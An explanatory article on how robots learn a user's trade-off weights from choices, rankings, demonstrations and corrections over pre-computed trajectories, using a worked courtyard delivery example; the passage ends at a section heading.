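# Learning a User's Trade-Off Weights from Feedback on Pre-Computed Robot Trajectories

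## What is the robot learning, and why compute trajectories first?

A robot can adapt its movements to a user by learning trade-off weights from their feedback. It shows the user a few possible motions, and the user picks the one they like best. From a series of these choices, the robot estimates the weights, which represent how much the user cares about speed compared with smoothness, safety or any other property on which the motions differ. Roboticists call this active preference learning, "active" because the robot selects which motions to show. In many versions, the robot computes every motion it might show before the user makes any choices, which saves time but limits what it can learn.

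A delivery robot crossing a busy courtyard can go fast, braking hard and swerving, or slowly and smoothly, or somewhere in between. The right choice depends on the user. Someone sending documents may want speed, while someone sending a cake probably does not. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study a delivery robot that weighs travel time against the terrain it drives over, and they argue that such trade-offs are often too subtle and context-dependent to encode by hand.

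The usual reason for not asking users for the weights directly is that people find weights hard to express and judge a robot by how it behaves, not by its motion planner's settings (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*). Weights also depend on units. A weight on travel time means one thing if time is measured in seconds and another if it is measured in minutes, so a planner can't use "time matters twice as much as smoothness" until somebody fixes the units.

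### The weighted-sum cost

A trajectory is one complete planned motion of the robot from start to goal, and a feature is a measured property of a trajectory. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table, and the features include the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. A feature can add up along the trajectory, as travel time does, or depend on the whole motion, as the closest approach to another vehicle does. Either kind works as long as the robot can compute it as one number per trajectory.

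Write f(P) for the list of feature values of a trajectory P, and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The cost of the trajectory is then

c(P, w) = w · f(P) = w₁f₁(P) + w₂f₂(P) + … + wₙfₙ(P),

and lower is better. Many papers write the same model with rewards, where higher is better; flipping the sign turns one into the other. With costs and non-negative weights, each feature has to measure something the user wants less of, so "distance from people" becomes "closeness to people".

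Doubling every weight doubles every cost without changing the ranking of the trajectories. Only the ratios between weights matter, so (3, 1), (30, 10) and (0.75, 0.25) all describe the same preferences. In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues therefore divide any set of weights by its sum to make the weights add up to one. Some researchers allow negative weights. Wilde and colleagues drew the weights of their simulated users from a unit circle and noticed that some of these users were irrational. For instance, a negative weight on heading would encourage an autonomous car not to follow the road.

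The weighted sum assumes that people find an extra unit of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting) exactly as bad on a rough ride as on a smooth one. A designer can soften this assumption through the choice of features. For example, Botros and colleagues measure discomfort as the integral of the squared jerk, so one violent jolt counts for more than several mild ones. The features are still combined in a weighted sum, mostly for convenience. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, describe linearity as a common assumption that keeps the Bayesian calculations tractable.

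### Four trajectories

In this invented example, the delivery robot has computed four trajectories across the courtyard and scored each on travel time and jerk, in arbitrary units. The two weights sum to one, so let w now stand for the weight on time and 1 − w for the weight on jerk.

| Trajectory | Time | Jerk | Cost | Cheapest for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 − 8w | w above 0.8 |
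| B | 2 | 5 | 5 − 3w | w from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 + 2w | w from 0.2 to 0.6 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 1 + 7w | w below 0.2 |

For example, the cost of A is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 9 = 9 − 8w. The boundaries in the last column are the weights at which two neighbouring trajectories have equal cost. D and C tie when 1 + 7w = 2 + 2w, which gives w = 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.6 for C and B and 0.8 for B and A.

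Wilde and colleagues call each interval an equivalence region, a set of weights for which the same trajectory is best. These regions help explain why people struggle to tune w by hand. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.55 doesn't change how the robot drives, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 replaces C with B, which halves the travel time and raises the jerk from 2 to 5.

A trajectory is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it in one feature without getting worse in another. All four trajectories are Pareto-optimal, because each beats every other on either time or jerk. A motion with time 5 and jerk 3 would not be, since C is both quicker and smoother, and no user who wants less of both could prefer that motion to C. If all the weights are above zero, any trajectory that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. However, Botros and colleagues note that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal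 solutions when the curve of best available trade-offs is not convex. "Weighted-sum optimal", which means having the lowest weighted sum for at least one setting of the weights, is therefore the stricter label.

Regret measures how much a wrongly learned weight hurts the user. It is the cost of the chosen trajectory under the true weights, minus the cost of the best trajectory under those same weights. Suppose the user's true weight on time is 0.5. Then trajectories A, B, C and D have costs of 5, 3.5, 3 and 4.5, so the robot should drive C. If it has learned w = 0.7, it drives B instead, and the regret is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. Wilde and colleagues use the ratio of the two costs, here 3.5 / 3 or about 1.17, which is called relative regret below. If the robot errs by the same amount in the other direction and learns w = 0.3, it still drives C, and the regret is zero.

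### The learning loop

The robot starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the weights the user might have. Tung and colleagues start with a uniform distribution, in which every weight is equally likely, while Merker and colleagues start with one shaped by demonstrations the user has already given. The robot then shows the user a query, usually two trajectories, and asks which is better. It updates the belief with the answer and uses the new belief to choose the next query, aiming to make each answer as useful as possible. It repeats this for a set number of questions, then drives the trajectory that suits what it has learned.

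The update is Bayes' rule. In Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, it takes the form

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief in w,

where ∝ means "proportional to": the robot multiplies, for every possible w, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Weights that made the answer likely gain, and weights that made it surprising lose. The formula treats each answer as depending only on the query at hand and on the user's weights. A user who gets bored after ten questions, or who answers the eleventh to be consistent with the tenth, breaks that assumption.

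With more than a few features, there are too many possible weights to list, so in practice the robot keeps a sample of them. Tung and colleagues draw this sample with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights that spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability.

After the last round of feedback, Wilde and colleagues compute the average weight under the final belief and return the best trajectory for that average. Because the cost is linear in the weights, a trajectory's expected cost under the belief equals its cost at the average weight. The returned trajectory therefore also minimises the expected cost, and with it the expected regret.

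The robot learns weights so that, in a new scene, it can plan a motion nobody has rated. For a single courtyard, it would be quicker for the user to look at four trajectories and pick one. But tomorrow's delivery has a different start and goal and other people in the way, so none of the four will fit. The weights still apply, at least if the user's tastes have not changed with the scene.

### What an answer implies

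To compute P(answer | query, w) for the update, the robot needs a model of how people choose. In the error-free model, the user always picks the trajectory with the lower cost. If the robot shows B and C and the user picks C, then 2 + 2w ≤ 5 − 3w, so the robot can rule out weights above 0.6. If it then shows C and D and the user picks C again, it can also rule out weights below 0.2. The remaining range, 0.2 to 0.6, is a poor estimate of the weight, but C has the lowest cost throughout it, so the robot knows for certain that C is the right trajectory.

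With more features, each answer still gives one linear inequality. Wilde and colleagues stack these inequalities into a matrix. The feasible set contains the weights that satisfy all the inequalities and lie within the bounds given for the weights.

The error-free model cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the user's weight is 0.5 and they click on B by accident, the robot permanently rules out the true weight. Users may also answer wrongly because they care about something that is not among the features, or because the two options are nearly equally good. A simple fix is to assume that, with some fixed probability p between one half and one, the user picks the trajectory that is better under their true weight. Later answers can then correct for a wrong one. Wilde and colleagues use p = 0.85 in their experiments.

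A fixed p ignores how hard the question is, though, and few people would confuse A with D as readily as B with C. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice model, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, trace to work in psychology and neuroscience. In it, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of minus its cost. For a query with two trajectories P and Q this gives

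P(user picks P) = exp(−β c(P, w)) / [exp(−β c(P, w)) + exp(−β c(Q, w))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [c(Q, w) − c(P, w)])).

The choice probabilities depend on the two costs only through their difference. β is the consistency parameter, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the user picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows the user approaches the error-free model. For the user with w = 0.5, C has a lower cost than B by 0.5, so they pick C 62% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 5. Between A and C, where the difference is 2, they pick C 88% of the time even at β = 1.

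What the robot learns from the same answer depends on which of the three models it uses. For simplicity, suppose the robot considers only five possible weights and initially assigns them equal probability. It shows B and C, and the user picks C.

| Weight on time | Best trajectory | Belief before | After, error-free | After, fixed p = 0.85 | After, Boltzmann β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
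| 0.1 | D | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With the error-free and fixed-error models, the robot learns only which side of 0.6 the weight is on. With the Boltzmann model it also leans towards weights far from the boundary, because a user with w = 0.1 would have found the question easy, while a user with w = 0.5 could easily have chosen the other trajectory. If the user then picks C over D, the Boltzmann probabilities of the five weights become roughly 0.18, 0.27, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. The average weight is about 0.45, so the robot drives C, but after two answers this noisy it gives only a 54% chance to the two weights for which C is best.

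The extra detail is useful only if it is accurate, and a simpler model may be enough. Wilde and colleagues simulated users who followed the Boltzmann model, and the robot still learned well from them using the fixed p of 0.85.

The earlier claim that only the ratios of the weights matter holds for ranking trajectories, but not for the Boltzmann formula. There, multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the overall size of the weights affects how noisy the user appears to be. If the weights are made to sum to one, β alone controls this noise. Tung and colleagues leave β out and let the length of the weight vector vary between zero and one, so the length controls the noise instead.

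This basic method has changed little since 2020. In 2026, Tung and colleagues and Merker and colleagues still use a linear model, Boltzmann choices and a Bayesian update. Merker and colleagues modify the choice model by giving each feature its own consistency parameter, which they set to zero for any feature they assume the person is ignoring.

### Why the robot computes its trajectories beforehand

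Computing trajectories in advance shortens the user's wait between questions. The robot could plan two new trajectories before each question, but planning even one good trajectory means solving an optimisation problem over a long sequence of movements, and choosing a good question means comparing many trajectories. Botros and colleagues observe that solving the planning problem on the spot may be impractical if it is computationally intensive. In *APReL*, Bıyık and colleagues note that generating each new query between answers takes significant time.

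A finite list also makes it much easier to find a good question. Tung and colleagues explain that searching all possible trajectories for the most informative pair is a non-convex problem, so the search often gets stuck on a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall. With a list, the robot can score every pair and keep the best. The four courtyard trajectories make six pairs, and 200 trajectories make 19,900, which a computer can score quickly when each score is a short sum over sampled weights.

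Wilde and colleagues also used the list to check the numerical solver in their driving simulations. The solver sometimes returned a poor path, so they compared each result with the paths they had sampled earlier and used a stored path whenever it scored better.

These lists vary widely in size and make-up. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 queries from random actions to speed up the choice of questions. Wilde and colleagues compared 200 trajectories, each optimal for some weights, with that earlier method and its 500,000 random pairs. For a mobile robot moving on a discrete grid of motions, they ended up with between 5 and 32 trajectories per route. Merker and colleagues built 50,000 trajectories for each of their two simulated scenes. They took 5,000 random pairs of start and goal, joined each pair with a straight line in the space of the arm's joint angles,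 and bent each line in ten random, smooth ways. How best to fill such a list is a separate problem, because random and optimal motions support quite different questions.

Computing trajectories in advance removes only some of the waiting. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) attributes the slowness of asking one question at a time to two steps in every round, the optimisation that finds the question and the sampling that represents the robot's belief. A stored list of trajectories speeds up the optimisation, but the robot still has to sample its new belief after each answer because it cannot know the answer in advance. Some systems therefore choose questions in batches, although the later questions in a batch are then chosen without the answers to the earlier ones.

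Computing trajectories first has two drawbacks. The trajectories are specific to one scene, so a new start and goal require a new list. Wilde and colleagues had to prepare a separate list for each of the three routes they tested. The robot can also only ask about trajectories on the list. Tung and colleagues object that searching only stored behaviour may miss the rare but informative comparisons needed to identify what the user wants.

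### Three sets that are easy to confuse

The candidate set contains every trajectory the robot has computed and could show. In the courtyard, these are A, B, C and D. A query is the few trajectories the user sees in one question, such as B and C. The choice set contains the options the user is assumed to have chosen from when giving feedback, whether or not the robot showed them.

For an ordinary query, the choice set is usually assumed to be the same as the query. A user who picks C over B has not judged D, so the denominator of the Boltzmann formula contains only the two trajectories shown. Other kinds of feedback can involve a larger choice set. When a user steers the robot through a motion by hand, they choose among all the motions they could have produced, most of which the robot has neither shown nor computed.

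The robot's conclusion should depend on which alternatives the user had in mind. Suppose the user watches the robot drive C and says that this is exactly how they want it done. Assuming the remark is free of error, w is below 0.6 if the user was comparing C only with B, and between 0.2 and 0.6 if they knew of all four trajectories.

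## What do demonstrations, corrections and choices say about the weights?

When a user approves of trajectory C, the robot can narrow down the weights only if it knows what the user compared C with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback, from a click on a screen to a shove on the robot's arm, as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the user chooses roughly in line with their true preferences. To learn from a new kind of feedback, the robot needs the choice set and a "grounding", a rule that assigns a trajectory to every option, because it can compute costs only for trajectories.

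If option o stands for the trajectory T(o), the Boltzmann choice model becomes

P(user picks o | w) = exp(−β c(T(o), w)) / Σ exp(−β c(T(o′), w)),

where the sum runs over every option o′ in the choice set. The table gives the choice set and grounding for five kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Options the user chose from | Trajectory each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice between two | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
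| Demonstration | Every feasible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the user could have given | The planned trajectory, bent by that push |
| Improved proposal | The robot's proposal and the user's version | The trajectory itself |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The motion so far followed by standing still, or the full plan |

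The last row shows why the recipe is useful. A user who presses the off button has preferred stopping on the spot to the rest of the plan. The robot can compute the features of both, so even this press gives information about how the user weighs speed and jerk.

A cost that all the options share cancels out of the fraction, so the robot learns only about features on which the options differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the features are going on the rug, dirtying it and reaching the goal. The robot can't learn how much the goal matters from a choice between two paths that both reach it, or from a correction, because every path a correction could produce still ends at the goal. It can learn this from a demonstration, since the user could have stopped somewhere else.

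The exponential form can also be justified by maximum entropy. Suppose the only information about the user is that the options they choose have an average cost ε above that of the best one. Of all the probability distributions with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one β, and sloppier users have a larger ε and a lower β. For the courtyard user with w = 0.5, choosing among all four trajectories at β = 1 gives an average excess cost of about 0.46. With only B and C, the same β gives 0.19. So β is not a fixed trait of the person, and a value fitted to one kind of feedback may not suit another.

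### Choices, rankings and sliders

In the error-free model, a preference for P over Q gives one linear inequality, w · (f(P) − f(Q)) ≤ 0. It confines the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary whose position depends only on how the two trajectories differ. In the courtyard, A takes 7 units less time than D and has 8 units more jerk. A user who prefers A to D must have −7w + 8(1 − w) ≤ 0, so w is at least 8/15, or about 0.53. Three trajectories could still be best, because C has the lowest cost for w up to 0.6.

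One choice between two trajectories gives the robot at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Showing more trajectories is the simplest way to get more information from each choice. A user who picks C from all four gives the robot as much information in one answer as in the two earlier choices between pairs, but has to watch four motions first.

A ranking narrows the range of w more than a single choice does. The user with w = 0.5 would rank the four as C, B, D, A. Ranking C first puts w between 0.2 and 0.6, ranking B over D raises the lower end to 0.4, and ranking D over A lowers the upper end to 8/15. The last two comparisons help even though neither involves C, the trajectory the user wants. The usual likelihood treats a ranking as three Boltzmann choices and multiplies their probabilities: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the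 last two. At β = 1 this user would give the correct ranking only about 20% of the time, so a robot that took every ranking literally would often be wrong. Bıyık also uses rankings to learn several sets of preferences at once when the answers come from different people.

Users sometimes can't decide, and a robot that insists on a choice will treat a shrug as a preference. To allow for "about equal", a designer can require one trajectory to win by some margin m:

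P(user picks P) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[c(P, w) − c(Q, w) + m])),

with the same formula for Q after swapping the two costs. "About equal" gets the remaining probability. For a user without errors, this answer means that the costs differ by less than m, which bounds the weight on both sides. If m = 0.5 and the user finds B and C about equal, w lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If they find A and D about equal, it lies between 0.5 and 0.57. The second range is narrower because A and D differ so much in time and jerk that only a small range of weights can balance them. The drawback is that the robot has to guess m, and a user who says "about equal" out of boredom will mislead it badly.

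Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" also let the robot locate the region of bad trajectories and mostly avoid it. This matters for the lower-body exoskeleton Bıyık describes, because the wearer feels each trial gait, so a bad one is uncomfortable as well as uninformative. A three-label rating can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. But all the "good" gaits get the same label, so the robot still needs comparisons to tell them apart.

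A choice also doesn't show how strongly the user prefers the winner. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the click with a slider that the user moves further towards a trajectory the more they prefer it. In the simplest model, the distance the slider moves is proportional to the difference in cost, plus some noise. The number of units of cost per centimetre is unknown for a given user, but two answers can determine it. Suppose a user moves the slider as far towards D when comparing A and D as towards C when comparing B and C. Without noise, the two cost differences are equal, so 8 − 15w = 3 − 5w and w = 0.5. Clicking on D and C instead would only have narrowed w to between 0 and 8/15.

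This precision depends on people using the slider consistently. Wilde and colleagues found that the slider improved learning in simulations, and their two user studies suggest that it also helps in practice. The studies were small, with 18 and 14 participants according to Bıyık. Bıyık also notes that a slider would be impractical for more than two trajectories at a time.

### Demonstrations

For a demonstration, the sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over every feasible trajectory, and nobody can list them all for a robot arm or a car. If the sum is about the same for all weights, it can safely be dropped, so that each weight is scored by the cost of the demonstration alone. Bıyık writes the starting belief this way, with only the numerator. In the courtyard, however, the sum is not about the same for all weights. The table shows the robot's belief after a demonstration of C, with β = 1, if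 it starts with the same five equally likely weights as before and treats the four known trajectories as the only feasible ones.

| Weight on time | Best trajectory | Belief, with the sum | Belief, numerator only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | D | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | C | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | B | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Without the sum, the most likely weight is 0.1, but a user with that weight should have demonstrated D. The error arises because C's time feature is larger than its jerk feature, so C's cost is lowest when time has little weight. The sum corrects this by accounting for D's even lower cost at w = 0.1.

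Robots usually approximate the sum. Jeon and colleagues list methods that fit a simple curve to the costs near the demonstration, and others that sample trajectories and reweight them to correct for the sampler's bias towards some of them. A stored candidate set can supply the sample. In their own simulations, Jeon and colleagues used the optimal trajectory for each of many weights, then added noisy variants to include motions that were not optimal for any weight. A missing alternative can matter a lot. Without D in the sample, even a perfect demonstration of C would put no lower limit on w. Assuming the wrong choice set also causes problems when learning from the other kinds of feedback.

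Demonstrations are informative because the user has implicitly rejected many alternatives, but they are hard to give. Steering an arm with many joints takes skill, and a clumsy demonstration may reflect the controls more than the user's wishes. People may also not want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık cites driving research by Basu and colleagues in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they had in their own demonstrations.

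### Physical corrections

A correction requires less of the user, who changes only the part of the motion they dislike. The user pushes the robot at one moment, and the robot must infer from that push how the rest of the trajectory should change. In the grounding that Jeon and colleagues describe, the robot looks for the trajectory closest to its original plan that keeps the same start and goal and passes through the new point. The distance measure penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring points, so the effect of the push spreads along the path. For example, if a path has five points and the user pushes the middle one 10 cm to the left, minimising the sum of squared changes in displacement between neighbouring points moves the second and fourth points 5 cm to the left and leaves the ends where they were.

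Before 2017, most robots that responded to pushes changed their trajectory but not their objective, so they would make the same mistake on the next delivery. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should also learn from the push. They used the choice model to derive an approximate rule for the most probable weights.

Let P be the planned trajectory and P⁺ the trajectory bent by the push. The logarithm of the likelihood is

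−β w · f(P⁺) − log Σ exp(−β w · f(P′)),

where P′ runs over the trajectories that all possible pushes would produce. The cheapest trajectories dominate the sum, and the robot chose P because it was cheapest under its current weights. So replace the whole sum with the single term for P, which leaves −β w · (f(P⁺) − f(P)). Next, assume that before the push the robot's belief was a bell curve with variance σ² around its current estimate w_old. This adds −‖w − w_old‖² / 2σ², a penalty for moving far from that estimate. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

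w_new = w_old − s (f(P⁺) − f(P)), with step size s = βσ².

The weight on a feature rises if the push reduced that feature and falls if the push increased it. Suppose the courtyard robot believes w = 0.7 and drives B, and the user holds it back so that the bent trajectory has the features of C. The feature difference is +2 in time and −3 in jerk. With s = 0.05, the weights move from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.45), or about (0.57, 0.43) after rescaling to sum to one. The robot then switches to C. With s = 0.02, w falls only to 0.65 and the user has to push again. With s = 0.3, w drops to 0.08 and the robot drives D, which is far slower than the user asked for.

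The rule needs only one subtraction per feature, so a robot can apply it while it is still moving. But it keeps only a single estimate of the weights instead of a full belief, though Losey and O'Malley later added a way to track the uncertainty. Replacing the sum with one term also discards information, because the update ignores the other pushes the user could have given. The rule treats every change in the features as intended, even changes the user didn't notice, which is a problem if people attend to only one or two features while teaching.

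### Improving on a proposal

The same update works even when the user neither demonstrates a good trajectory nor corrects the current one optimally. In coactive learning, the robot proposes the trajectory that scores best under its current weights, the user returns one that is somewhat better, and the robot shifts its weights in the direction of the difference between the two trajectories' features. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, developed this method for robot arms and proved a bound on the robot's average regret.

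The bound depends on how much the user improves each proposal. If the robot proposes A to the user with w = 0.5, its cost exceeds that of C, the best trajectory, by 2. By suggesting B, the user removes 1.5 of that excess, a fraction α = 0.75. By suggesting D, they remove only a quarter. Suppose the user removes at least a fraction α in every round t, apart from a shortfall ξₜ in the rounds where they do worse. After T rounds,

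average regret ≤ 2C‖w‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector and C is an upper limit on the length of any trajectory's feature vector.

To prove the bound, let v be the robot's own weights, which start at zero, and let the step size be one. Each round increases w · v by exactly the user's improvement to the proposal, measured in true cost, so after T rounds w · v equals the total improvement. The robot proposed the trajectory with the lowest cost under v, so the user's version can't have a lower cost under v, and the update has no positive component along v. Each update therefore adds at most 4C² to the squared length of v, so after T rounds its length is at most 2C√T. Since w · v is at most the product of the two lengths, the total improvement is at most 2C‖w‖√T. Each improvement removes at least a fraction α of that round's regret, apart from the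 shortfall, so dividing by αT gives the bound.

The robot needs four times as many rounds to halve the first term. It needs a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee if the user removes a tenth of the excess in each round instead of all of it. The second term doesn't shrink with experience if the user keeps making the same mistakes. The result covers the average over all rounds, including the bad early ones, and doesn't guarantee that v ends up close to w.

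Jain and colleagues let users give feedback in two ways. They could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list on a screen, or correct a single point on the path. They made these corrections by moving the arm on a Baxter robot or by dragging a marker in a simulator for a PR2. Five people each taught Baxter ten grocery-checkout tasks. On average, each task took about three selections from the list, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. Users relied more on moving the arm for the harder tasks. Afterwards, their average ratings of their own robots' trajectories ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5.

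A second experiment compared coactive learning with a method that treats each improved trajectory as optimal. The researchers scored both on how well they ranked expert-rated trajectories, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.89 on grocery tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while the other method scored 0.45 and 0.54. Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to contradictions that build up when a learner treats every small improvement as optimal. The two methods also fit their weights with different algorithms, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a difference this large is a good reason to treat a casual correction only as a preference for the new trajectory over the old one.

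### When the user steps in

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) adopts the modest interpretation and adds information from before the correction. A user who watches the robot for six seconds and then grabs it presumably found the first few seconds acceptable. The method turns both parts of the episode into pairwise preferences. After the intervention, it ranks the corrected motion above the motion the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Before the intervention, it ranks each moment above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the user acted. With the linear cost used here, each of these pairs would add a half-space, just as a click does.

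Wang tested the idea on 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. Pairs from after the intervention were good for inferring where the user wanted the object to go. Pairs from before it were better for predicting when the user would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point pairs from afterwards. A model that combined both kinds did well on both tests, but was not significantly better on either than the best model that used one kind alone. It remained accurate for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

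The result that most challenges the weighted-sum approach is that linear value functions did worse than small neural networks at inferring the goal, whichever kind of pair they were trained on. With point-by-point pairs, the linear function scored 1.57 and the neural network scored 0.07, where zero is perfect. The features described things like progress and alignment with a candidate goal at each instant, so the result doesn't show that a weighted sum of travel time and jerk would fail in the same way. The training also used the true goals, which makes it hard to tell how much the preferences contributed. Wang did not use the learned values to control the robot, so it is unknown whether they would save users any later corrections.

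### Combining demonstrations with choices

The robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind, if each piece of feedback depends only on the user's weights. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that trades off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer first supplies weights that work in two scenes. Many other weights fit those scenes equally well, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. One improved trajectory and one choice between two trajectories then rule out enough weights that all the remaining ones produce the right motion in all four scenes.

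To study the order of feedback, Jeon and colleagues ran a larger simulation in eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing, with 50 settings of the true weights. At each of ten steps, the robot asked for either a demonstration or a choice, whichever it predicted would shrink the set of possible weights more. Demonstrations were the better request at first, and choices later. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer steps than choices alone.

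Bıyık recommends the same order for a related reason. The user decides what a demonstration shows, so the robot can't direct it at what is still uncertain. A choice covers less, but the robot can select the two trajectories. It therefore makes sense to estimate the weights roughly from the demonstration first, then use the questions to resolve whatever is still unclear.

However, the simulated users in the grid worlds never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations, the hardest feedback for real people to give well. In the courtyard, one demonstration of C at β = 1 raises the combined probability of the two weights for which C is best from 40% to 60%, compared with 54% after two choices at the same β. If the controls are awkward and β should be only 0.3 for the demonstration, the probability rises only to 45%, and two choices would have been a better use of the user's time.

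## What can a fixed set of trajectories reveal, and what can it never reveal?

More questions help only while the robot has new ones to ask. K stored trajectories form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so with four trajectories the courtyard robot can ask six different questions. An error-free choice between P and Q shows only which side of the boundary w · (f(P) − f(Q)) = 0, called a cut, the user's weights are on.

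| Pair | Cut at w = | Preferred below the cut | Preferred above the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, D | 0.2 | D | C |
| B, D | 0.4 | D | B |
| A, D | 0.533 | D | A |
| B, C | 0.6 | C | B |
| A, C | 0.7 | C | A |
| A, B | 0.8 | B | A |

The six cuts divide the range of weights into seven intervals. If the robot always asks about the cut nearest the middle of the remaining intervals, it needs at most three questions to find the interval containing the user's weight. Suppose the user's weight w is 0.85. They pick B over C, then A over C, then A over B, so w is above 0.8. The robot can now predict the answers to the other three questions. A user with w = 0.95 would have given the same six answers, so the robot can't distinguish these two users no matter how many questions it asks.

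A robot that could make up any comparison would not have this problem. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method for that setting that provably converges to the user's true weights. It also proves that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions to get within ε of the user's utility, where d is the number of weights. The number of questions needed in that setting rises slowly with the precision required, whereas the courtyard robot can't make its estimate any more precise after its third question.

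Four trajectories can give at most six cuts, one per pair. If P beats Q on every feature, all users give the same answer and the pair makes no cut. Different pairs can also make the same cut.

With three features, the possible weights fill a triangle and each cut is a straight line across it. The lines divide the triangle into cells, and users whose weights lie in the same cell rank all the trajectories in the same order. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) describes the same geometry for people who prefer whatever lies closest to their ideal. Most rankings have no cell, so no weights produce them. In the courtyard, only 7 of the 24 rankings of four trajectories have one.

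The cuts also depend on one another. A user who is indifferent between P and Q, and between Q and R, must be indifferent between P and R, so the three cuts meet at one point. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) notes this for comparisons between objects in a plane. In the triangle of weights, three trajectories therefore make at most six cells, although three unrelated lines could make seven. Because so few rankings are possible, an active learner can find the right one for n objects in d dimensions with on the order of d log n questions on average. A robot with 200 trajectories has 19,900 possible questions but would run out of useful ones long before asking them all.

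### Cells, regions and the next courtyard

Cells are finer than the equivalence regions introduced earlier. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so if C is best for two settings of the weights, it is also best for every setting on the line between them. In the courtyard, C's region contains three cells, B's contains two, and A's and D's contain one each. The cuts at 0.4, 0.533 and 0.7 fall inside regions, so they refine the estimate of w without changing which trajectory is best.

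A robot that only has to handle the current scene can work with regions alone. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), each answer removes at least one region, and learning stops when all the remaining weights lead to the same path. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) extends the idea to users who make mistakes. Its method keeps one probability per region and multiplies it by p if the region lies wholly on the side the user chose, by 1 − p if it lies wholly on the other side, and by one half if the cut runs through it.

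This makes the belief small and fast to update, but the factor of one half is crude. Suppose each of the four courtyard regions starts at 25% and p = 0.85. A user with w = 0.5, who wants C, truthfully picks B over D. The cut at 0.4 runs through C's region, so that region gets the factor of one half and falls to 21%, while A and B rise to 36% each. Later answers can correct this, but Wilde and colleagues noted in 2020 that in some problems every available question changes the belief in only a few regions, which makes learning slow.

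Confusing 0.85 with 0.95 is harmless in this courtyard because A is best for both. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue for this kind of reason that pinning down every weight can waste questions. But weights that are equivalent in one scene may not be in another. Suppose tomorrow's courtyard offers only E, with time 2 and jerk 12, and F, with time 3 and jerk 3. Their costs are 12 − 10w and 3, which are equal at w = 0.9. The user with w = 0.85 wants F and the user with w = 0.95 wants E, and the wrong choice gives either user a regret of 0.5. If the robot's belief is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the average weight is 0.9, so E and F have the same expected cost and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. It could have learned which one the user prefers by asking about E and F, which is why Tung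 and colleagues vary the scene as well as the trajectories.

### Getting more than a side out of an answer

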